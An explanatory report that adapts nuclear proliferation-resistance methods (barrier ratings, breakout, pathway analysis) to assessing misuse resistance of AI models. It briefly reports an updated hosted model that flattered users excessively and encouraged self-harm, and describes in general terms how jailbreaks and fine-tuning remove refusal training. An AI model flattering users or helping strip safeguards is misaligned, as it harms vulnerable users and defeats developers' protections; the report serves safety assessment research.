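# Misuse resistance in AI models, assessed by the methods of nuclear proliferation resistance

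## What proliferation resistance is, and why compare it with AI misuse

Civilian nuclear power and nuclear weapons depend on much of the same material, equipment and expertise. A country that enriches uranium for power stations has machines that could also enrich it for weapons, and used reactor fuel contains plutonium. Since the 1970s, engineers and arms-control specialists have tried to judge how much a reactor, or a whole fuel cycle (the steps from the uranium mine to the waste store), would hinder a government that wanted to use it to make weapons. They call this quality proliferation resistance and have written formal methods for assessing it.

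AI developers have a similar problem. A model that helps a biologist plan an experiment or an engineer secure a network may also help someone who means harm, so developers add safeguards to make misuse harder. Misuse resistance means the features of an AI model, and of how its developer deploys it, that impede people from using it to cause serious harm. It is an open question whether the nuclear methods can help assess those safeguards more systematically.

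### The Como definition

Proliferation resistance is usually defined as whatever in a nuclear energy system impedes a state that seeks nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives through diversion of nuclear material, undeclared production of it, or misuse of technology. Specialists agreed on this definition in 2002 at a workshop in Como, Italy, held under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011), or Generation IV method for short, adopts the same definition.

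Diversion means taking material from stocks that the state has declared to inspectors. A state can do this secretly or openly. Undeclared production means making material without the inspectors' knowledge, possibly in a plant they visit. Misuse of technology is the broadest of these terms and includes, for example, copying equipment from a declared plant and installing the copy in a hidden one.

The definition of proliferation resistance covers operating practices, institutional arrangements and inspections as well as hardware. Analysts therefore distinguish intrinsic barriers, which are part of the design, from extrinsic barriers, which institutions supply. The adversary is always the state that hosts the system. Theft or sabotage by a terrorist group falls under physical protection, a related concept that the Generation IV method assesses with separate measures. The definition of misuse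 resistance does not separate adversaries in this way, because a hobbyist and an intelligence service can download the same AI model.

The definition uses the verb "impede" rather than "prevent". *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (National Research Council, 2013), a US National Academies review of the field, warns in its glossary (Appendix E) that people often take "proliferation resistant" to mean "proliferation proof", which no fuel cycle is.

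### Resistance and risk

Two countries could buy the same reactor and run it under the same inspections. The reactor's proliferation resistance would be much the same in both, but the proliferation risk could be quite different, because one country may have no wish for weapons while the other may have a hostile neighbour and a team of weapons physicists already at work.

Some analysts, the National Research Council committee reported, define proliferation risk through three terms: the likelihood that a state chooses a particular route to a weapon (L), the probability that it succeeds on that route (P), and the consequences if it does (C). In the ordinary arithmetic of risk, an analyst would multiply the three for each route and add up the results:

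Risk = Σᵢ Lᵢ × Pᵢ × Cᵢ, where i runs over all the routes open to the state.

The committee used this definition without endorsing it, and suggested that analysts and the people they advise should decide for themselves what "risk" means. It was cautious because the formula is hard to apply. To estimate L, an analyst has to know a government's motives, intentions and technical abilities, which probably requires access to intelligence reports. The list of routes can also change, since a motivated state may keep inventing new ones.

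Proliferation resistance affects P, because barriers lower the chance of success, and L, because a state is less likely to choose a route that looks slow and expensive. It does not fully determine either term. The Generation IV working group excluded the likelihood of an attempt from its method. Evaluators take a threat as given and assess how the system would respond to it. Their results show a designer what a state would run into if it tried to proliferate, while national threat assessors judge whether it will try.

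The same distinction applies to AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, proposes estimating the likelihood and severity of harm from the setting in which a model runs, the people who might misuse it, the abilities it would give them, and society's capacity to withstand the damage. This is an estimate of risk. Misuse resistance excludes the number of people who want to cause harm and how well society would cope, because neither is a property of a model or its deployment. A more resistant model can also carry more risk. For example, a very capable model with good safeguards may carry much more risk than a weak model with none, if enough people work at getting past the safeguards.

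### How the idea developed

The first large assessments date from the late 1970s. Under President Carter, the United States ran the Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program, and the IAEA convened the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, with more than 60 countries and international organisations taking part. Both ended in 1980, and their conclusions differed on how much the choice of technology matters. The American study rated the ordinary light water reactor cycle, with spent fuel going into storage, as more resistant than cycles that handle highly enriched uranium or pure plutonium. The international study did not rank any cycle as most resistant and gave more weight to institutions than to engineering. Both concluded that no technical arrangement would be immune to a state determined to get weapons, according to a later summary by the Generation IV International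 Forum working group.

Interest revived in the mid-1990s, when American scientists studied what to do with surplus weapons plutonium. In 1999 the US Department of Energy and its Nuclear Energy Research Advisory Committee (NERAC) set up a task force (TOPS). Its report, NERAC's *Technological Opportunities to Increase the Proliferation Resistance of Global Civilian Nuclear Power* (2000), described resistance as "a matter of degree, not an absolute attribute". The task force drew up a list of barriers, applied it to several reactor systems in a preliminary way, and called for better methods of assessment. It also noted that states seeking nuclear weapons had generally preferred a dedicated military programme to diverting material under inspection, so the choice of civilian technology probably has only a modest effect on how many countries acquire weapons. But some governments had used civilian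 programmes as a pretext or as a source of equipment and trained staff.

The Como workshop followed in 2002. That December, the Generation IV International Forum, in which several countries jointly develop the next generation of reactors, convened the working group that wrote its method. The group released a public version in 2006, tested it on an example sodium-cooled fast reactor in 2007 and 2008, and issued the sixth revision in September 2011. Two years later, the National Academies committee criticised how analysts had carried out assessments of this general type, above all their handling of expert judgement.

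### Weights, hosting, fine-tuning and refusals

An AI model such as the language model behind a chatbot is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), explains that the weights determine how the model behaves and capture what it has learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

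The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send requests through a website or a programming interface. It sees the traffic and can put filters around the model, check who its customers are, close accounts, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but Tse and colleagues point out that most releases leave out the training data and the software that produced the weights.

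Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language commercial developers neglect. Fine-tuning can add abilities but also weaken safeguards, sometimes by accident. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can degrade a model's safety training.

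The safeguard that most users meet is refusal training, in which a developer trains the model on harmful requests until it reliably refuses them. The refusal behavior is stored in the model's weights, which may still contain all the knowledge needed for a harmful answer. A user of a hosted model can look for a wording that gets round the refusal, called a jailbreak. Someone who has the weights can also train the refusals away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled. Filters outside the model don't prevent misuse once it is on someone else's machine, because the user can trivially switch them off (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026).

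A developer can reliably withdraw an AI model from use only if it has not released the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. A company that keeps a model hosted can still publish the weights later.

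Open-weight and closed models also don't differ much in ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones, and the Singapore document puts the gap at only several months. If the gap stays this small, an ability that worries a developer of hosted models today will be available for download fairly soon.

### The problem the two fields share

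Nobody has found a way to prevent all harmful uses of nuclear technology or AI while keeping the useful ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the central agreement in nuclear arms control, partly accommodates this. States with nuclear weapons agree to help the others with civilian nuclear power, and the others accept inspections in return. The technology still has both civilian and military uses, but the arrangement is meant to make the military use slow, expensive and visible.

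In AI, too, the same property often serves both good and harmful uses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that people can modify an open-weight model for good or bad purposes by the same means. Network defenders run such models on their own machines to look for software flaws, and attackers can look for the same flaws. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data has had real success for some subjects. But according to Casper and colleagues, it remains an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely related as offensive hacking and defensive security.

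The two fields are most alike in what they have concluded about their own barriers. The National Research Council committee wrote that a highly motivated, technically capable state will be able to overcome the barriers to proliferation. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a defence against tampering can do is make the work sufficiently onerous. An assessment would have to begin by asking how onerous the work is, for whom, and compared with what other route to the same harm. For the largest open-weight models, for instance, Tse and colleagues think the computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune them still confine the danger mostly to well-resourced groups. These requirements are a barrier even when a model has no safeguards.

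Nuclear analysts have spent decades on questions of this form, but AI assessors have no settled way of answering them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call for developers to assess large-scale risks but leave most of the method undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still struggle to test reliably how robust a safeguard is, so its effect on real attackers is uncertain. These gaps do not prove that the nuclear methods would help, and some critics think AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear power for the analogy to guide policy (for example, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* in AI Frontiers).

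### Whether anyone has tried it

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have applied a nuclear proliferation resistance method to an AI model. Nuclear-materials conference papers or online forums may contain an exception, but the main AI literature does not appear to. Researchers have instead borrowed from other branches of the nuclear field.

Reactor safety is the most popular source of nuclear methods for assessing AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the technique engineers use to estimate how likely a chain of failures is to damage a reactor core. Assessors using the adapted method trace causal paths from an AI system's abilities to harms in society, rate the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, and record their assumptions. These paths look much like the pathways in a proliferation study, but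 the method estimates total risk, whereas a resistance assessment estimates how hard the system makes a route for an actor who has already chosen it.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, trace AI risk modelling to five research traditions: probabilistic safety engineering, the analysis of catastrophic AI risk, the quantification of cybersecurity risk, Bayesian causal inference, and the study of intolerable risk thresholds. Their account includes a landmark 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, but proliferation resistance is not among the five traditions. This gap is slightly odd because, unlike an accidental failure such as a broken pump, misuse involves a person looking for a model's weakest point, as a state that wants a weapon does with a nuclear plant.

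Other work draws on nuclear inspection and security. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to check on states. She rates a shared database of public information on AI development as highly feasible, and an itemised inventory of data-centre hardware as much less feasible, since no body has the power to demand one. These tools check whether rules are being followed and don't measure how well a model resists misuse. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws lessons from the layered defences of nuclear sites, which belong to physical protection. Arguello, in *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, likens model weights to fissile material and argues for guarding them accordingly, but offers no scoring method.

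Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration have tested whether the company's models could help someone with nuclear proliferation. They also built a classifier that told worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. This work deals with nuclear weapons but does not use the methods for rating a reactor's proliferation resistance.

No one has rated an AI pathway on the Generation IV measures, so there is no worked case to learn from. Evidence on whether the structure carries over to AI must come from nuclear assessments and experiments with AI safeguards, neither of which was designed to answer this question.

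## Barriers built into a system and barriers placed around it

The plutonium in a power reactor's used fuel is hard to take because the fuel is heavy and dangerously radioactive, and the plutonium is chemically mixed with other materials. Anyone trying to take it would also have to get past guards, cameras and inspectors who keep count of the fuel. The weight, radiation and chemical form are intrinsic barriers, which are part of the system's physical or technical design. The guards, cameras and inspections are extrinsic barriers, which institutions supply from outside.

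Nuclear specialists use the word "safeguards" for the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that a state has not diverted material, so their safeguards are always extrinsic. AI developers call any protective feature a safeguard, including features inside the model. To avoid confusion, "inspections" below refers to safeguards in the nuclear sense.

### The TOPS barriers

The TOPS task force of NERAC drew up a list of barriers that many later methods build on. It divided intrinsic barriers into material barriers, which make a material less attractive for weapons, and technical barriers, which make it hard to reach the material or misuse the plant. It rated how much each barrier matters against four kinds of adversary. The table gives its ratings for two of them, a technically sophisticated state acting openly and a non-state group such as a terrorist organisation.

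| Intrinsic barrier | What it concerns | Sophisticated state, openly | Sub-national group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Material* | | | |
| Isotopic | Mix of isotopes in the material | Moderate | High |
| Chemical | Processing needed to separate the material | Very low | High |
| Radiological | Danger of handling it | Very low | High |
| Mass and bulk | Difficulty of moving it | Very low | Moderate |
| Detectability | Ease of finding it with instruments | Not applicable | High |
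| *Technical* | | | |
| Facility unattractiveness | Difficulty of adapting the plant for weapons | Moderate | Very low |
| Facility accessibility | Difficulty of getting at the material inside | Very low | Moderate |
| Available mass | Amount of usable material present | Moderate | High |
| Detectability of diversion | Ease of noticing that material has gone | Very low | Moderate |
| Skills and knowledge | Expertise the work demands | Low | Moderate |
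| Time | How long the work takes | Very low | High |

The strength of a barrier depends on the adversary. Radiation seriously hinders a small group but barely hinders a state with an established nuclear industry. None of the eleven barriers rates above moderate against a sophisticated state acting openly, and six rate very low.

The extrinsic barriers in the TOPS report include IAEA inspections, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the constraints that supplier countries impose, and a country's own guards and material accounts. The task force did not rate these in a table as it did the intrinsic barriers. Under its method, an assessor rates the intrinsic barriers first, then works out what institutions must add for the two together to meet a required standard. Setting that standard is a political decision. In an annex introducing the list, the US Department of Energy describes barriers as ways to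 counter vulnerabilities. The department cautions that the framework cannot yet score or rank technologies, partly because it has no way of weighting one attribute against another.

Specialists do not always agree on which barriers are intrinsic and which are extrinsic. The task force counted skills and time as intrinsic, but the National Research Council committee's hypothetical example of a TOPS-style assessment listed some of the task force's technical barriers as "extrinsic", apparently including facility access, technical capability and time. The US Department of Energy (2004) recommended designing advanced inspection techniques into every step of the fuel cycle as a way to increase extrinsic resistance. A camera built into a plant's wall is part of the plant, but it doesn't help unless an inspector looks at the pictures. On this view, a barrier is extrinsic if it depends on an institution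 continuing to do its job, wherever the hardware is.

### Whether to give credit for inspections

The Generation IV International Forum working group assesses both kinds of barrier together. One of its main aims is to understand how they interact and use that to improve the design. A feature that strengthens one barrier can weaken another. Sandia National Laboratories' *Gen IV PRPP Siting Study and 3S Study Update* (2026) gives an example from small reactors in remote places, some of which would have sealed cores. Sealing the core makes the fuel harder to reach but also harder to inspect. An analyst who looked only at the hardware would miss the inspection problem.

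Barriers can also substitute for each other. NERAC's task force argued that the more complete a system's intrinsic barriers are, the less intensive and costly the extrinsic ones need to be. But it did not think intrinsic barriers could be enough on their own. INPRO, an IAEA project on new reactor designs, likewise adopted the principle that both are essential and that "neither shall be considered sufficient by itself".

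The UK's National Nuclear Laboratory takes a different approach. When it compares reactors and fuel cycles, it gives no credit for inspections or security measures, even though in practice these would always apply in full. National Nuclear Laboratory's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* sets out several reasons. The laboratory wants to show how much protection comes from the design, since both INPRO and the Generation IV forum would like future systems to rely more on inherent features and less on institutions. It also wants a method that anyone can use and publish without knowing the security arrangements at a particular site, which are confidential. (The Generation IV working group deals with secrecy by using broad ranked categories that conceal the details, and by leaving finer studies to organisations that can protect them.)

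The laboratory's calculation is a simple product:

U = V × A

U is how useful a fuel cycle would be to a proliferator, V reflects the amount and quality of the fissile material in it, and A reflects how accessible that material is. The laboratory has used the method for several purposes, including comparing ways of managing Britain's stock of separated plutonium. In its experience, accessibility matters most, followed by the quality of the material. It treats the results only as relative rankings and thinks setting a pass mark would not be sensible.

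An American project that began in mid-2024 also leaves institutions out. In *Proliferation Resistance Assessment Methodology*, Chirayath, Chamberlin and colleagues define intrinsic proliferation resistance as the characteristics of a facility, system or material that impede the production, extraction or usefulness of weapons-usable material. They point out that the IAEA definition also covers extrinsic measures. Their definition doesn't mention a state or any other adversary. The team has drafted a list of twelve attributes of the reactor, its fuel and the facility, and is testing them on five reactor types. Leaving institutions out helps the team work towards a mostly quantitative method that gives different analysts the same results.

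Comparing intrinsic barriers alone is practical when a plant is still a design. The National Research Council committee observed that analysts of future fuel cycles know some of the engineering but have to make assumptions about inspections and institutional arrangements. An intrinsic-only comparison avoids those assumptions. It can help a designer choose between two reactors, but a government can't use it to judge how well either one would resist misuse under a working inspection regime.

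### Breakout

Breakout happens when a state openly abandons its treaty obligations and uses its civilian material or plants to make weapons. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, is the usual example. The Generation IV International Forum working group applies the term to overt diversion of declared material and overt misuse of declared facilities. It made breakout one of the four threats in its test on a sodium-cooled fast reactor, alongside concealed diversion, concealed misuse and theft.

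In a footnote, the National Research Council committee suggested that analysts could assess breakout by considering only intrinsic resistance, leaving out barriers created by inspections and other extrinsic measures. Inspections work mainly by raising the chance of detection, and a state that has announced its departure no longer cares about being detected. It can also expel the inspectors.

In a breakout, only the intrinsic barriers remain, and they may offer little protection against a capable state. Most of the TOPS ratings for a sophisticated state acting openly are low or very low. The National Nuclear Laboratory reports wide agreement that a state with advanced weapons expertise could, within reason, overcome the difficulties of using poor-quality material.

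Assessing breakout on intrinsic barriers alone is a simplification, because breakout removes only the extrinsic barriers that depend on the state's consent. Export controls, for example, are operated by other countries, which can keep refusing to sell equipment after the state has left the treaty.

### Sorting AI safeguards

An assessor applying the distinction to AI first has to decide what counts as the system. A hosted chatbot consists of a model, the filters around it, the servers and the company's rules for customers. A filter is intrinsic if the system is the whole service, because it is part of the technical design, but it is outside the system if the system is only the weights. The weights are the more useful boundary for most purposes, because they are what a user downloads or a thief copies.

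With the boundary there, refusal training is intrinsic because every copy of the model carries it, although someone who holds a copy can train it away fairly easily. Some nuclear barriers are also built in but adjustable. NERAC's task force noted that an older type of uranium enrichment plant would need major modifications to enrich far beyond its design level, while operators can rearrange a centrifuge plant relatively easily.

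A classifier that surrounds a hosted model is extrinsic. It is usually a separate AI model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The developer has to keep running it, much as an inspectorate has to keep watching its cameras. The comparison isn't exact, because a classifier can block an answer without human review, whereas a camera only produces evidence. An account monitoring system, which flags suspicious customers for staff to investigate, is closer to the nuclear case.

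A licence that forbids misuse is a purely extrinsic barrier, since it consists only of written terms and the prospect of enforcement. Unlike a classifier, it still applies legally after someone downloads the weights. But the developer can't see what people do with a model on their own machines, so a licence on an open-weight model is like a treaty without inspectors. It may restrain a company with a legal department but probably does little to restrain a criminal.

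Filtered training data is harder to classify. An institution does the filtering before the finished model exists, but the result is a feature of the weights, because the model never learned certain things. That makes the barrier intrinsic, though different from refusal training. Undoing refusals means unlocking knowledge the model already has, while a person misusing a well-filtered model must find the missing knowledge and either train it in or supply it with each request. The nearest nuclear comparison is ordinary reactor fuel of natural or low-enriched uranium, which the National Nuclear Laboratory considers a minimal proliferation risk because the material is not in a weapons-usable form to begin with.

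In terms of the laboratory's formula, filtering lowers something like V, the value of the material, while refusal training lowers something like A, the ease of getting at it. The laboratory found that access is usually the deciding factor for nuclear fuel, where reaching the material requires large, complicated industrial plants. There is little reason to expect the same for AI models with published weights, because their refusals are much easier to get past. How well filtering holds up varies with the subject and has to be tested by experiment.

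### Whether "inside the weights" means "hard to remove"

Much of the appeal of intrinsic barriers in the nuclear field is their durability. NERAC's task force pointed out that governments can abandon treaties and turn inspectors away, and that the money to pay guards can run out. It hoped that technical features would be more stable. If the same held for AI, an assessor could roughly rank safeguards by durability just by checking whether each is built into the system or placed around it.

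Barriers built into an AI model (intrinsic barriers) can be easier to remove than barriers placed around it (extrinsic barriers). Refusal training is in the model's weights and is easy to remove, but a customer of a hosted model can't remove a classifier that runs outside the weights. The customer can look for wordings that evade the classifier, but it will still check the next request. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on the developer's own servers. A customer could train away the refusals this way while the classifier kept working.

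Even in the nuclear field, barriers built into a system do not always last longer than barriers placed around it. The radiation from spent fuel is an intrinsic barrier, but the same task force warned that it weakens over decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, an extrinsic barrier, has been in force since 1970.

Any assessment of AI safeguards should therefore record location and durability separately. Location determines which barriers remain if the weights leave the developer's control. Durability depends on who is trying to remove the barrier and what resources they have. The adversary might be a customer with a chat window or a laboratory with the weights, a suitable dataset and plenty of computing power. The TOPS ratings already reflect this by giving each adversary a separate column. Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that are both inside the weights and hard to remove.

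### Breakout and the loss of weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, most of the extrinsic barriers remain on the developer's servers. The National Research Council committee's suggestion for breakout therefore has a counterpart in AI. An assessor can assume the weights have already been released or stolen, as is true of any open-weight model, and count only the barriers built into them, along with the skill and computing power needed to run and alter the model. For a hosted model, this method shows how much of the protection depends on keeping the weights secure. It would be a poor way to judge the hosted service that customers use, since it would rate a guarded model no higher than the same model given away.

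Some outside barriers remain after a model is downloaded, as they do after breakout. Criminal law still applies to a person who misuses the model, just as export controls still apply to a state that has left the treaty.

The parallel between a breakout and the publication of model weights is weaker when the actors are compared. In a breakout, the state that overcomes the barriers is the one that ran the plants and accepted the inspections. A developer that publishes weights generally hopes people will use them well, and the person who misuses them is someone else. The developer also chooses the release date, so it can test the model beforehand and decide against release, whereas a reactor designer has no say in when a government leaves a treaty.

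Theft fits even less well, because the Generation IV International Forum working group assesses it separately, under physical protection, even when the thief is a foreign state or takes only technical information. An assessor who did the same for AI models would judge published and stolen weights by different standards, although the misuser would have the same file in both cases.

Breakout is also visible, so other governments know which state has broken out and can respond with sanctions or force while it is still working towards a weapon. The publication of a model is visible too, but the people who later misuse it may never be discovered, and a developer may not notice that its model has been stolen.

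The largest difference is that model weights cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall the copies. A state that breaks out has a limited stock of material and a limited number of plants, all in known places, and it may later give them up or readmit inspectors. The closest nuclear equivalent to copying weights is secretly copying equipment from a declared plant, but the state still has to manufacture, install and run every duplicate.

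## How pathways to misuse are listed

A barrier matters only if it lies on a route that someone might take. Excellent locks on one store of nuclear material do little good if a government can get similar material from a laboratory next door. Analysts who use the Generation IV method therefore list the possible routes, or pathways, before they rate any barriers. A pathway is a sequence of actions by which an actor could reach a harmful goal, and each action is called a segment.

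In the Generation IV International Forum working group's method, analysts list the pathways before they estimate how hard each one would be. They define the threat, divide the nuclear system into elements, look for targets in each element, build segments around the targets and join the segments into pathways. *Development of a Methodology to Assess Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (Nishimura, Bari and colleagues, 2004) reports that the group tried the procedure on a hypothetical nuclear system in January 2004, partly to check that it was feasible in a coarse form.

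### Defining the threat

A threat consists of an actor, the actor's capabilities, an aim and a strategy. In a proliferation study the actor is the host state. The Generation IV International Forum working group assumes that this state has no nuclear weapons, physically controls the plants and has accepted international inspections. Its capabilities are its technical skills, money, workforce, uranium or thorium, general industry, and existing nuclear expertise and plants. Its aim includes the number and type of weapons it wants and how reliable they must be. A state that wants one crude device may use a reactor quite differently from a state that wants an arsenal. Analysts normally end the pathway at the first weapon, because acquiring it crosses a threshold whatever the state plans to do later.

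The working group lists five strategies. A state can divert declared material secretly or openly, misuse declared plants secretly or openly, or rely on hidden plants, which may be copies of the declared ones.

A new nuclear system can change what a state is capable of. A country that has never reprocessed fuel (chemically separated the plutonium from it) may gain new pathways if it acquires a reprocessing plant. Each study therefore has to specify whether it assumes the state's capabilities before or after the system arrived.

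The working group calls the full collection of threats a reference threat set. An analyst may study only part of the set but has to specify which part. Otherwise a reader could take a good result against secret diversion as evidence about open breakout, which the analyst never examined. Nishimura and colleagues point out that early in a design, when the plant's site is unknown, analysts can only use simplified threats. Analysts add detail as the site and the design become clearer. They also have to make reasonable assumptions about future adversaries, since the system must resist them for its whole working life.

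### Elements, targets and segments

A nuclear system is usually too large to search all at once, so analysts draw a boundary around it and divide what is inside into elements. An element is usually a facility, but it can also be part of a facility, a group of facilities or a transport link. Transport matters because a state or a thief can take material while it is moving between sites.

In each element, analysts look for targets, the things an actor could take, misuse or copy. Nuclear material is the easiest target to find. Analysts examine each stock and flow of it individually, including waste that contains very little. Small amounts count if the state might take a little at a time over a long period. Equipment targets are harder to identify, because an actor can seldom get far by misusing a single machine and may bring in extra equipment from outside. At this stage, analysts ask only what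 service a machine could provide. They consider its capacity, cost and difficulty of use later, so that they don't rule out a target too early.

The categories of target that analysts search under can also turn out to be too narrow. In 2004 Nishimura and colleagues defined proliferation targets as nuclear material and processes. By 2011 the working group also counted equipment and technology that a state could copy in a hidden plant.

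A segment pairs an action with a target. The action is diversion if the target is nuclear material, and misuse if it is a plant or a machine. Segments inside the declared nuclear system, such as taking fuel from a declared store, are internal. All others, such as processing that fuel in a hidden plant, are external. Analysts can find internal segments by working through the list of targets. External segments take more imagination, because analysts have to think of work outside the system that would complete a route.

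They then link the segments in a logical order. A complete proliferation pathway has three stages:

- **Acquisition** runs from the decision to get nuclear material until the state has it, in whatever form.
- **Processing** turns the material into a form that is ready for use in a weapon.
- **Fabrication** is the making and assembly of the weapon.

Each stage may contain several segments, and a state that acquires ready-to-use material can skip processing. Most studies do not need to examine fabrication in detail, presumably because it happens outside the civilian system and differs little between reactor designs.

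### Keeping the list complete and manageable

The number of pathways grows quickly as options are added. If a state has five ways to acquire material, four ways to process it and two ways to build a weapon, and can combine them freely, it has 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 pathways. If an analyst splits each option into three variants, the total becomes 15 × 12 × 6 = 1,080. A real study would have fewer, since many combinations make no sense, but nobody could examine every pathway in full detail.

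Analysts start with a coarse list and refine it. At first, they record little more about each segment of a pathway than the type and quantity of material, the place, and the general kind of inspection that might detect the action. They can then split the segment into smaller actions or add facts about it, such as how the plant is operating at the time, which instruments the inspectors use, how often those instruments give false alarms, and how the state might try to hide what it is doing.

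Analysts also group similar targets and study one from each group in depth. They can choose a representative target, whose inspections and results should be much like those of the rest of the group. Or they can choose a bounding target, the one they expect to have the worst outcome, so that a good result for it also covers the others.

Grouping can hide important differences. According to the Generation IV International Forum working group, if two targets in the same group have very different outcomes, analysts have missed an important attribute. The working group does not believe a perfect set of groups exists and expects analysts to revise theirs with experience. Some attributes depend on design details that engineers settle late, so analysts begin with assumptions that must later be checked against the detailed design.

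Analysts may drop a pathway if it is obviously not credible, if it closely resembles one already in the study, or if it adds nothing to the overall evaluation. They must justify and document each decision. The working group also wants studies to cover a plant's whole life, from design to decommissioning, and engineers to update the list of targets alongside the list of safety hazards as the design develops.

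### Trees, diagrams and Markov models

The working group does not prescribe a tool for building pathways, and the common ones are good at different things.

An event tree runs forwards from a starting event and branches at each step according to what happens, for example whether inspectors notice the action. Each route from the start to the end of a branch is one possible sequence, so an event tree is well suited to setting out a pathway step by step. For a coarse analysis, a network diagram with arrows between the segments serves the same purpose.

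To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with an outcome and works backwards to its possible causes, joining them with "and" if all are necessary or with "or" if any one would do. If an outcome requires C together with either A or B, the smallest sufficient combinations are {A, C} and {B, C}. The Generation IV International Forum working group cites research that Cojazzi and Renda published in 2005 on whether fault trees could identify every acquisition pathway in a given fuel cycle.

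Defenders can use the same logic. The working group defines a success set as a minimum set of equipment functions that, if protected, would defeat every combination available to the adversary. The set must include at least one function from each combination. If the combinations are {A, C} and {B, C}, protecting either C alone or both A and B is enough.

An influence diagram shows decisions, uncertain facts and results, with arrows to show how one affects another. It is more useful for finding causes that several segments share than for listing routes. For instance, a state's industrial skill may make many segments easier, and an analyst who looked at each segment separately could miss that.

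A Markov model represents a process as a set of conditions and the rates at which an actor moves from one to another. It can include waiting and repeated attempts, which are awkward to draw as a tree. If an actor completes a segment at a constant rate *a* and inspectors detect the attempt at a constant rate *d*, the chance that the actor finishes first is *a*/(*a* + *d*). The working group cites two papers by Yue and colleagues (2008, 2009) that apply Markov models to its pathways.

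All these tools work only with what analysts put into them. A fault tree may reveal a combination of known steps that nobody had noticed, but it can't include a step that the analysts didn't think of, and a determined adversary may invent one.

### The IAEA's acquisition path analysis

The IAEA also lists pathways, but to plan inspections in a particular country rather than to improve a reactor design. Its method, acquisition path analysis, examines the technically plausible paths by which a state could get material suitable for a weapon (IAEA, 2014). Analysts start from all the country's nuclear activities and its related technical capabilities. They break each path into steps and set an objective for detecting each step. In one of the agency's examples, a state takes material from one declared plant, secretly misuses another, and carries out two further steps in undeclared facilities, which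 gives inspectors four steps to detect.

The analysis ends when the state has material in a form suitable for a weapon, so it has no fabrication stage. The IAEA considers only whether a path is technically plausible, not whether the state intends to follow it. The Generation IV working group also leaves out the likelihood of an attempt, but its analysts do assume an aim and a strategy. After the analysis, the IAEA plans its inspections using six factors specific to the state, including its nuclear capabilities and how well it cooperates with inspectors, which the IAEA regards as factual and objectively assessed.

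Some inspection agreements cover only particular plants or items. For these agreements, the agency uses a narrower diversion path analysis, which considers only how the state could remove the material under inspection or misuse the plants and items.

In the 1980s the IAEA's staff analysed how states could divert material from each type of plant and drew up a standard list of inspection activities, the Safeguards Criteria. The list left out the objectives behind these activities, and by the IAEA's own account, the focus shifted from meeting the objectives to completing the activities. AI developers could make the same mistake if they turned an analysis of threats into a fixed set of tests and then forgot the analysis.

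The older criteria were also based on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a form suitable for weapons. Under the approach the agency set out in 2014, inspection objectives can differ between states, depending on what each can do.

Tailoring the analysis makes it harder to keep consistent. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets the IAEA's country teams do the analysis in a standard way. The teams apply common goals for how well inspections should cover a path and set detection targets for its steps. The software then calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection that would meet those targets.

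*Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* proposes a more mathematical version of acquisition path analysis. Analysts would build a network model of a state's capabilities, rank the plausible paths, and then evaluate the state's options for proliferating or complying alongside the IAEA's objectives. The IAEA's own path analysis is purely technical and does not consider the state's choices.

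### Sensitive information

A good list of pathways could also help someone who wants to follow one. The IAEA assumes certain methods of concealment when it designs inspections for a particular plant, and it keeps those methods confidential. Weapons laboratories and national regulators classify other details that a full analysis might need. Under the Generation IV International Forum working group's rule, only organisations that can control such information should carry out evaluations that use or create it.

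Analysts can often avoid the problem by replacing details with ranked categories. In studies of theft and sabotage, for example, they can place each part of a plant in one of seven accessibility categories, from public areas such as a visitor centre to places nobody enters in normal operation. A reader learns that one area is harder to reach than another, but not how anyone would get into either. The working group offers similar rankings for how attractive a material is and how easily someone could disable a piece of equipment.

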